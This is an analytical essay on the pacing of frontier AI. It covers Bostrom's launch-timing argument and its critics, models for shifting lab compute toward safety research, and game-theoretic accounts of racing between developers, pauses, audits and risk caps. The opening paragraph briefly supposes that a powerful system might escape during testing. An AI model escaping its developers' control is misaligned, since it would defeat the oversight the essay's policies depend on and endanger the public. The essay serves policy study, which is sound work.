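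This plan's weak point is its assumption that the danger starts at launch. A powerful system might escape during testing, or someone might steal it. Gan (2026), who examines pauses as rules for a laboratory's compute in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of a safety limit. Hurrying to develop the capability would be a mistake if most of the danger arose during development.

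Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. If governments pause too early, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Development might move to less careful countries, or to the military under a national security exemption. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent.

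The form of the pause matters too. Bostrom is most favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but brings more danger of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban could stop development from moving elsewhere, but only with strict enforcement, which might become oppressive.

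He gives no probabilities for these failures, so his list can't show that a pause would be harmful on balance. Some of the failures are reasons to design a pause well. For instance, inspectors could check military data centres, and an agreement could set a date on which the pause ends unless governments renew it.

### Whose deaths set the deadline?

Bostrom once gave nearly the opposite advice. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live, anywhere in the universe. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny share of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion.

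The two papers would give different advice even under the same assumptions about AI, because they differ on whose interests count. If all future generations count, the deaths of people alive today hardly affect the total, and the only risk that matters much during the wait is extinction from another cause. If only existing people count, about 2.5 percent of those whom a launch might have saved die with each year of waiting, and benefits to later generations can't offset that loss.

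People alive today also differ in how much they would benefit from speed. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 48 percent for someone with 10 years left to live and 13 percent for someone with 60. He notes that people who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

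Even modest concern for future generations changes the answer a great deal. If the starting risk is again 50 percent, with a yearly cut of 5 percent, waiting 22 years instead of 9 shortens existing people's life expectancy by about a tenth but lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 32 to 16 percent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the 2026 paper reckless, partly because it focuses narrowly on existing people. He thinks this focus lets Bostrom disown the conclusions as following from just one moral view, while policymakers read them as advice. He is also appalled that launching at once can be the best option even at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model, that happens only if safety research cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year, but Häggström's objection doesn't depend on that figure. He argues that most people care about more than their own well-being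 and would find such a gamble absurd.

Replying to similar criticism in an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He said philosophers commonly work out what follows from a single view, as he did in his earlier papers on future generations. He also argued that governments give far more weight to their present citizens than to people in the distant future. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

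This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. The surgery comparison strengthens his objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and a developer who launched superintelligence would affect billions of people who had never given theirs.

Another critic in that discussion pointed out that the 97 percent limit would also justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Both choices give the same average lifespan. Bostrom answered that the simple calculation shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. But the comparison shows that his calculation gives no weight to what survivors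 could carry on, a gap that Jones points out in his own model.

Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only route to long life. Bostrom considers a fall in ordinary death rates but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then be no worse for them than waiting less than 10 years at today's death rates. Medical research could therefore make waiting much less harmful.

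### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Concern for future generations doesn't always favour slower progress, though it is a strong reason for patience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which stagnation carries no risk. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making society richer sooner, since richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

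The argument depends on the difference between state risk, which builds up with time spent in a condition, and step risk, which comes with each advance in capability. Suppose humanity must pass through five levels of technology before it is safe. It spends 20 years at each level, with a 0.2 percent risk of extinction per year, and each advance carries a further 1 percent risk. The total risk of extinction is about 22 percent. If progress doubles in speed and each advance stays as dangerous as before, the total falls to about 14 percent, because people spend half as long exposed to the yearly risk.

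Moving faster might also make each advance more dangerous, since developers would have less time for testing. If the risk of each advance rose from 1 to 3 percent, the total would be back at about 22 percent. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth increases step risk when the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. They still hold that the safest growth rate is positive as long as there is any state risk.

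This is a convincing case against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse an acceleration that is neutral between sectors, so protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. A company that makes its models more capable without speeding up safety research is not accelerating both in this way. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, cites AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that extra computing power helps people build unsafe AI more than safe AI. If that is right, even general economic growth could make AI more dangerous.

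The same commenter suggests that faster growth may bring the same dangers sooner. That is true of step risk when haste doesn't make the steps worse, but state risk falls when people spend less time exposed to it. Gan notes that a pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. Governments that pause the training of more powerful models therefore have good reason to speed up work on vaccines and defences against cyberattacks in the meantime.

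## Which work should give up compute to pay for safety research?

The safety research that can make a slowdown worthwhile needs compute. An AI laboratory also uses compute to run finished models for customers and to do capability research. All three use the same chips, so giving more compute to safety research means either reducing service to customers or taking compute from capability research, which delays better models.

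Safety took only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, according to a company estimate cited in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. By Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of that year. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

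### A fifth of the compute or a third of the budget

The best-known pledge is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to controlling AI much smarter than people. The pledge left out any compute the company secured later, so it was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the July 2023 amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and little more than 1 percent after four.

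OpenAI apparently didn't keep even this promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team that was to lead the work, who said the team never got close to 20 percent. One said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. Tech Brew relays a New Yorker report that the team got only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

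In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that more compute and bigger models make AI more capable but don't solve the safety problems. They don't estimate how much risk this spending would remove, so the figure is best read as a demand for very different priorities.

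If a lab uses 55 percent of its compute for safety and capability research combined, a third of that research budget is about 18 percent of the lab's total compute. Unless the research budget grows, all the extra compute for safety comes out of capability research.

### Four ways to slow a lab

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out four options for the US government:

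- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. For example, labs might have to use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Compute floors, such as at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capability research.
- A lag on the models that labs use to automate AI research. A lab could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
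- A cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, which would have to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

The pause is the easiest to introduce, but the AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be best. A cap lets labs move quickly when they can show that doing so is safe, and it rewards them for choosing safer but less efficient designs. Fixed floors slow progress mostly while models are still fairly weak, although extra time is more useful later, when models are more dangerous and can help with safety research. But a cap depends on assessors estimating risks that nobody can measure well, while companies press them for lower estimates.

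Under the floors, all the reallocated compute would come from capability research. A lab that now uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers would have to use more for them. IFP, a think tank, similarly proposes that once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, resources should move from it either to serving customers and building applications or to research that makes further automation safer.

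### What customers lose either way

Gan compares the two sources of compute by how much service customers lose for each reduction in risk. He doesn't assume that the compute should come from capability research.

His model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models also speed up capability research. But the pace of that research rises only with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving its share slows it by about 30 percent at first and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

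Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces every later danger. The hazard, or the chance per month that catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened yet, is

(*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*^(−*S*).

*h* is the state risk from the current model, and *k* is the step risk of moving to a stronger one. Both rise as models improve. A month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. Half of the learning from this research needs no dedicated compute, since staff also learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling that share from 5 to 20 percent makes learning only 50 percent faster overall.

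A regulator chooses the shares that make catastrophe least likely, within two limits. The service budget caps customers' losses, in the main case at 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

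The main inputs are one group's judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the year of slack and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but only as an example. It also guessed that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. The compute shares are his own assumptions. He also tries a 25 percent risk at full speed, which is well above the 5 to 10 percent medians from surveys of AI researchers.

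### When each source is cheaper

Taking compute from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays advances in AI. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each more dangerous model arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the current one. In Gan's main case, the extra time for safety knowledge matters more than the longer exposure, and a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, taking compute from customers would remove more hazard.

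Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research is finished. Each percentage point of compute taken from that research delays its completion by about three days.

How much those three days matter depends on whether customers could use the freed compute. If they could use all of it at once, their share would jump to 95 percent. They would then lose 68 percent more in services if the compute for safety research came from capability research than if it came directly from them. That is too large a loss for 25 percent more protection, so customers would be the better source. But if chips built for training couldn't serve customers, their share would stay at 45 percent. Taking compute from capability research would then lose them 6 percent less in services than taking it from them directly, and would also protect more,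 so capability research would be the better source.

The next unit of safety compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the takeoff period ends, and from capability research if they could use less.

This threshold is very sensitive to some of the assumptions:

| Change to the main case | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use |
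| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Extra service loses value faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Extra service loses value more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |
| Service budget of 34.5% | 106.5% | Capability research |

The value of extra service matters because the more compute customers lose, the more they miss each further unit. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of service, and uses powers of one quarter and three quarters for the faster and slower cases in the table. A larger service budget has a similar effect because it takes more from customers, so they miss the next unit more. The length of the takeoff period hardly changes the answer.

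Gan concludes that capability research should give up compute for safety research at Anthropic, where at least 73 percent of compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This is reasonable but not certain, because the 73 percent includes free users and internal work, and the conclusion would change if research's share were below 64 percent. At OpenAI, research and development took an estimated three quarters of compute spending in 2024, which is above that threshold, and about half in 2025, which is below it.

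Two features of the model make taking compute from customers look better than it should. First, capability research stops permanently once AI outperforms the top experts, which frees compute for customers. A lab that kept working towards superintelligence would free no compute at that point, so customers would lose less if that point were delayed.

Second, the comparison above counts lost services in full, even if a catastrophe would have prevented customers from receiving them. With 14.8 percent of compute going to safety throughout, as in that comparison, the chance of catastrophe before the takeoff period ends is still 58 percent. If each month's services are weighted by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet, customers lose only about 9 percent more when the compute comes from capability research than when it comes from customer services, not 68 percent more. Capability research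 is then the better source even if customers could use all the freed compute. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, the same correction lowers the extra loss only to about 53 percent, and customer services are still the better source. So people who think catastrophe is very likely have a stronger reason to take the compute from capability research.

### Why safety work is worth more early

When the service budget is small, the timing of safety work can matter more than where its compute comes from. The table shows Gan's results when all the extra compute comes from customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent, and the service budget is 11.5 percent.

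| Safety's share of compute | Catastrophe risk (75% at full speed) | Catastrophe risk (25% at full speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| 25.8% for the first year, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Safety research done in the first year is in time to protect against most of the danger, because three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when there is less of it and the models running on it are worse. Doing the research earlier lowers the risk from 58 to 51 percent with no further loss of services.

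If the regulator can also cut capability research, the risk falls by less than one further point in the main case. It falls by a further 8.5 points if research uses a larger share of the compute (65 percent) and customers cannot use the compute that is freed.

A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still appalling, and it stays that high mainly because the service budget is tiny. The budget is about 0.4 percent of the services customers would receive over five years, because most of those services come after the takeoff period. The largest budget Gan tries, about 2.2 percent of five-year services, lowers the risk to 21 percent when capability research also gives up compute. Anyone who believed the 75 percent figure should want a budget at least that large.

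Working early seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry to a powerful system and then pause. The disagreement is about whether safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, and whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares start dates for a 12-month pause. If productivity stays constant and early findings stay useful, it is best to start immediately. If productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the early findings become useless, it is best to start in month 9. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent, so an early pause is the safer choice when nobody knows which case applies.

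### Promising both a risk cap and a deadline

Governments may want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that development won't fall too far behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* proves that nobody can guarantee both without knowing that safety research is at least somewhat productive.

For the same scenario, Gan sets the cap at a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the cap. At that rate, catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.

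Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times. Even with all compute devoted to it, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months: 18 months at full speed plus a year's delay. But if safety research is only half as productive as assumed, reaching the cap takes at least 34 months, and no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. Meeting both requires productivity of at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the assumed figure.

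In practice the requirement is higher, because some compute must go to developing the models. Gan finds a policy that works at 69 percent or above. Under this policy, the lab devotes all its compute to safety research for the first year and doesn't advance capability. Compute quadruples during that year, so the lab can then follow the original 18-month path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and put the rest into safety.

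Less drastic versions cost customers less but require more productive safety research:

| Learning period, then development | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Catastrophe risk at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 69% | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months, then 40% of compute to safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |
| 12 months, then 5% of compute to safety | 108% | 4.7% | 9% |

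These are large reductions from 75 percent, and losing 4 to 13 percent of five years' services looks like a modest sacrifice for them. But the first policy gives customers no services for 30 months. A company with no revenue for that long could hardly keep doubling its compute every six months, as the scenario requires, unless a government or very patient investors paid for it. The estimated losses also depend on customers returning to a 45 percent share afterwards. If they could use more, they would lose more with each month of delay.

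A monthly cap also limits total risk less than it appears to. A hazard that stayed at 0.049 for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policies in the table do much better only because their hazard is far below the cap most of the time. A government that cares about total risk should therefore limit the chance of catastrophe over the whole period.

Floors, pauses and lags fix when each advance arrives but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario by about 5 percentage points, and a lag on research models would raise it by about 17, because people would spend longer with dangerous models without gaining any protection. With a risk cap, weak safety research delays development instead. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the version of the cap that he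 simulates would delay development by 25 months.

The choice between these rules therefore depends on how much a month of safety research lowers the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan shows that evidence about this would be valuable even if it only ruled out the worst cases. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, rather than only below 69 percent of it, could keep both promises while giving up about a third as many services.

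### Safety work that also makes models more capable

Any rule that sets aside compute for safety requires someone to distinguish safety research from capability research, and much work is both. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The AI Futures Project assumes that requiring at least 25 percent of compute to go to safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. Under its proposed floors, that would double the effective amount of capability research.

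For a regulator who must fix the shares in advance, this overlap between safety and capability work is a bigger problem than uncertainty about how well safety research works. Gan tests fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, the best fixed rule leaves the risk at most 0.15 points higher than a rule chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Safety work then speeds up development, so customers lose less than the regulator allowed for, and a better-informed regulator would have given safety research more compute.

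The AI Futures Project would make labs publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, so that no one would have to judge each project. A lab that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum share of compute for safety would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if labs misused all of it, and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the system worked. But labs might keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most.

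Auditors would also need better records than labs now keep. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent is based on best-effort labels for a single week, and the company plans its compute as one pool. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 provides for outside audits of the companies' safety controls but, as Gan points out, doesn't set a share of compute for safety.

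## Does one developer's caution lower the risk when others keep racing?

When a laboratory moves compute into safety research, it alone accepts slower progress or worse service, while everyone shares the lower risk. Economists call such a benefit a public good because people who don't contribute to it enjoy it as much as those who do. Markets usually supply too little of a public good, and competition makes the shortage worse if the careful developer also loses customers to its rivals.

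Two company heads describe their position in much the same way. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

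### Two developers and one market

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. A careful developer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and a fast one adds 15. If they move at the same speed, they split the market equally. If only one is fast, it gets 70 and the careful one gets 30. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The table shows what a developer can expect to earn, with the total risk of catastrophe in brackets.

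| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 45 (10%) | 24 (20%) |
| Developer is fast | 56 (20%) | 35 (30%) |

Each developer expects 11 more from going fast than from being careful, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both go fast and expect 35 each, although both would prefer the 45 they could each expect by being careful together.

One developer's caution lowers the risk here from 30 to 20 percent. But the careful developer loses 11 and its rival gains 21, while the rest of humanity benefits from the lower risk without giving anything up.

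The developer would choose caution if it stood to lose more than a further 110 in a catastrophe, because the expected loss from ten percentage points of extra risk would then exceed the 11 it gains from speed. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) derives a threshold of this kind and argues that the race stops only if developers bear the losses from a catastrophe. No court could collect damages after extinction, so a government would have to charge for the risk in advance, for example with a fee of more than 11 for going fast. It would also need a way to tell which developers were going fast.

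Making speed less valuable would also work. If the faster developer got 55 percent of the market instead of 70, both developers would do better by being careful.

### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses any safety level *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't mind who builds a safe AI, and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

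Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds ε/*n* to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

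The table gives the risk from their formulas, with μ = 2 throughout.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. A leader who knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead, while one with no information chooses precautions suited to an average race. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

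Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people) divide fixed resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. The reason, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a firm that drops out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win. People who run AI companies can therefore sincerely warn of extinction while they keep building AI.

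### Cheaper compute

The price of compute affects the race too, though not always in the same direction. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager suppose that developers buy compute and split it between performance, which wins the race, and safety. If *X*ₚ is the compute for performance and *X*ₛ the compute for safety, then

performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, and odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × performance^(−θ).

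*A* and *B* measure how productive the compute is, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as models improve. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute raises the odds of safety by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but lowers them by 29 percent when θ is 2.

For identical developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. A tax on chips could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, and Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. They checked their conclusions numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them.

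### How much one lab can achieve alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of one lab's restraint. He uses the takeoff scenario from his work on compute shares (18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe), but has three competing labs each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

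The gap is so wide because a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. The common rule requires a cut of only 0.0025, to offset ordinary impatience. The racing lab's threshold is 0.005 higher because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and another 0.075 higher because speed improves its chance of commercial leadership.

Gan set the pull of the prize at 0.075 because that value makes labs in the model choose 50 percent. The figure is therefore how strong competition would have to be to explain racing at that speed, not a finding about real companies.

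The next table shows what happens if one lab cuts its capability research and the other two respond in their own interest. The first lab's chance of winning the commercial prize follows from Gan's formulas.

| One lab's research share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe risk | Its chance of winning the prize | Risk if all three made the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 33% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 19% | 52% |
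| 5% | 44% | 65% | 14% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 1% | 6% |

One lab's caution lowers the risk by up to 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. That would greatly benefit everyone else, but the lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and few investors would fund that. A lab that stays competitive achieves much less. Cutting its research share to 10 percent reduces its chance of winning by two-fifths and lowers the risk by only 7 points.

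### When rivals answer restraint with restraint

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it, but real companies can watch their rivals and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. Safety improves at a constant rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability exceeds safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

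Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than keeping level with safety. What the firms do depends on how this compares with the hazard they face if they race:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the danger is smaller than what both firms gain by advancing together. They race.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, it is greater than what a firm gains by advancing alone. Pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety, is stable, but racing forever is not.
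- In between, each firm races if it expects its rival to race and paces if it expects its rival to pace.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be 16 percent better off pacing together than racing together. But a leader that slows down alone ends up about 1.5 percent worse off, so it keeps racing. If safety improved faster, at *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain.

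This result is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but the cutoffs are based on weighing the danger only against the firms' profits. In the model, a disaster costs a firm its future income. Everyone else would lose their lives, so firms could find racing worthwhile at a level of risk that the public would never accept.

Restraint also depends on firms being able to observe each other's development. A firm that can develop a model in secret for long enough can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this lag. This is consistent with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models concern different information. Teams are tempted to cut corners when they know a rival is close behind, but slowing down is safer if they can see that the rival has slowed down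 too.

Even this second kind of information can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. Quicker detection can then make each firm wait for the other to stop first, and if trust is low enough, neither ever stops.

So far, restraint by a single company has been brief. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in September. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a credible commitment to go slower should lead competitors to slow down too, but a two-week pause is too short to test this.

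### Building frontier AI as a hedge

Some people who fear AI build it anyway. They can call this a hedge, on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but that rushing would be reckless too. He says Anthropic sought a middle way, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes others compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei added that the risk depends on how developers train, test and hold back their models.

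The earlier example shows when this hedge lowers the risk. Suppose two fast developers would otherwise lead, with a total risk of 30 percent. If a careful developer replaces one of them, the risk falls to 20 percent. If it joins as a third and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 35 percent. If nobody else would have built powerful AI, the careful developer creates a 5 percent risk. With two fast developers already certain to build, joining lowers the risk on average only if the chance of displacing one of them is above one in three. Otherwise, the careful developer must make the others safer by more than 5 points in total.

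The argument that one developer's caution lowers the risk holds only if others will build powerful AI anyway, a careful developer has real influence, and its presence does little to speed up the race.

Anthropic has good reason to worry about who would take its place if it slowed down alone. In a June post reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company warned that without global coordination, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi criticises Amodei for committing to the race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

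The critics are right that the belief that powerful AI is inevitable is partly self-fulfilling, because each company that decides to build it gives the others more reason to think someone will. But one company's withdrawal would not prove that nobody will build it, and Amodei's call for a slowdown assumes only that the pace can change. The first premise is strong as a claim that somebody will eventually build powerful AI, but much weaker as a claim that nobody can delay it by several years.

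There is some evidence that one developer's caution influences others. After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind backed the call to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had. Endorsements demand little of a company, though, and a company can favour common rules simply because they would bind its rivals too. The promise about evaluators is better evidence because it places a burden on OpenAI and people can check whether the company keeps it.

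Backing the more careful developer may not always make AI safer. Jensen and his co-authors find that a very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. But they find that a moderate subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful often makes the race more dangerous, because its rivals cut corners to keep up. Funders who invest in a careful lab to make AI safer are relying on that lab being much more careful than its rivals.

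The premise about speed is the weakest for a company in Anthropic's position. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a leader can hardly be adding little speed. In Gan's model, a third lab raises the catastrophe risk from 53 to 75 percent even if it contributes no extra hazard at a given pace, simply because all the labs then race harder. A careful entrant would have to undo 22 points of risk before it did any good. (The increase would be smaller if the entrant replaced a lab that would have existed anyway.)

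Häggström objects that Amodei dismisses the theoretical case for extinction by appealing to his experience of building AI, without explaining what that experience has taught him. He also worries that ambition distorts Amodei's judgement. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, which answers part of the charge. But the hedge still relies on company leaders to judge whether they are being cautious enough, when they have a lot of money and status at stake.

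### Changing the payoffs

If incentives drive developers to race, the remedy is to change those incentives for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that no lab can realistically slow down alone.

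In September Amodei proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) sets out. Companies would first admit permanent outside evaluators. Those in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators wouldn't change the payoffs by themselves, but they would make it harder to break a later agreement in secret. Amodei says some of the coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. (Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals.)

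The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention speed.

Suppose the audits halved the risk from every developer in the example. With both developers fast, the total risk would fall from 30 to 15 percent, which is better than one developer's caution achieves. But the gain from going fast would rise from 11 to 15.5, because the faster developer would be more likely to survive to enjoy its larger share. Gan finds the same pattern. If every lab raised safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would put 75 percent into capability research instead of 50, and the risk would fall only to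 about 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would fall to about 4 percent.

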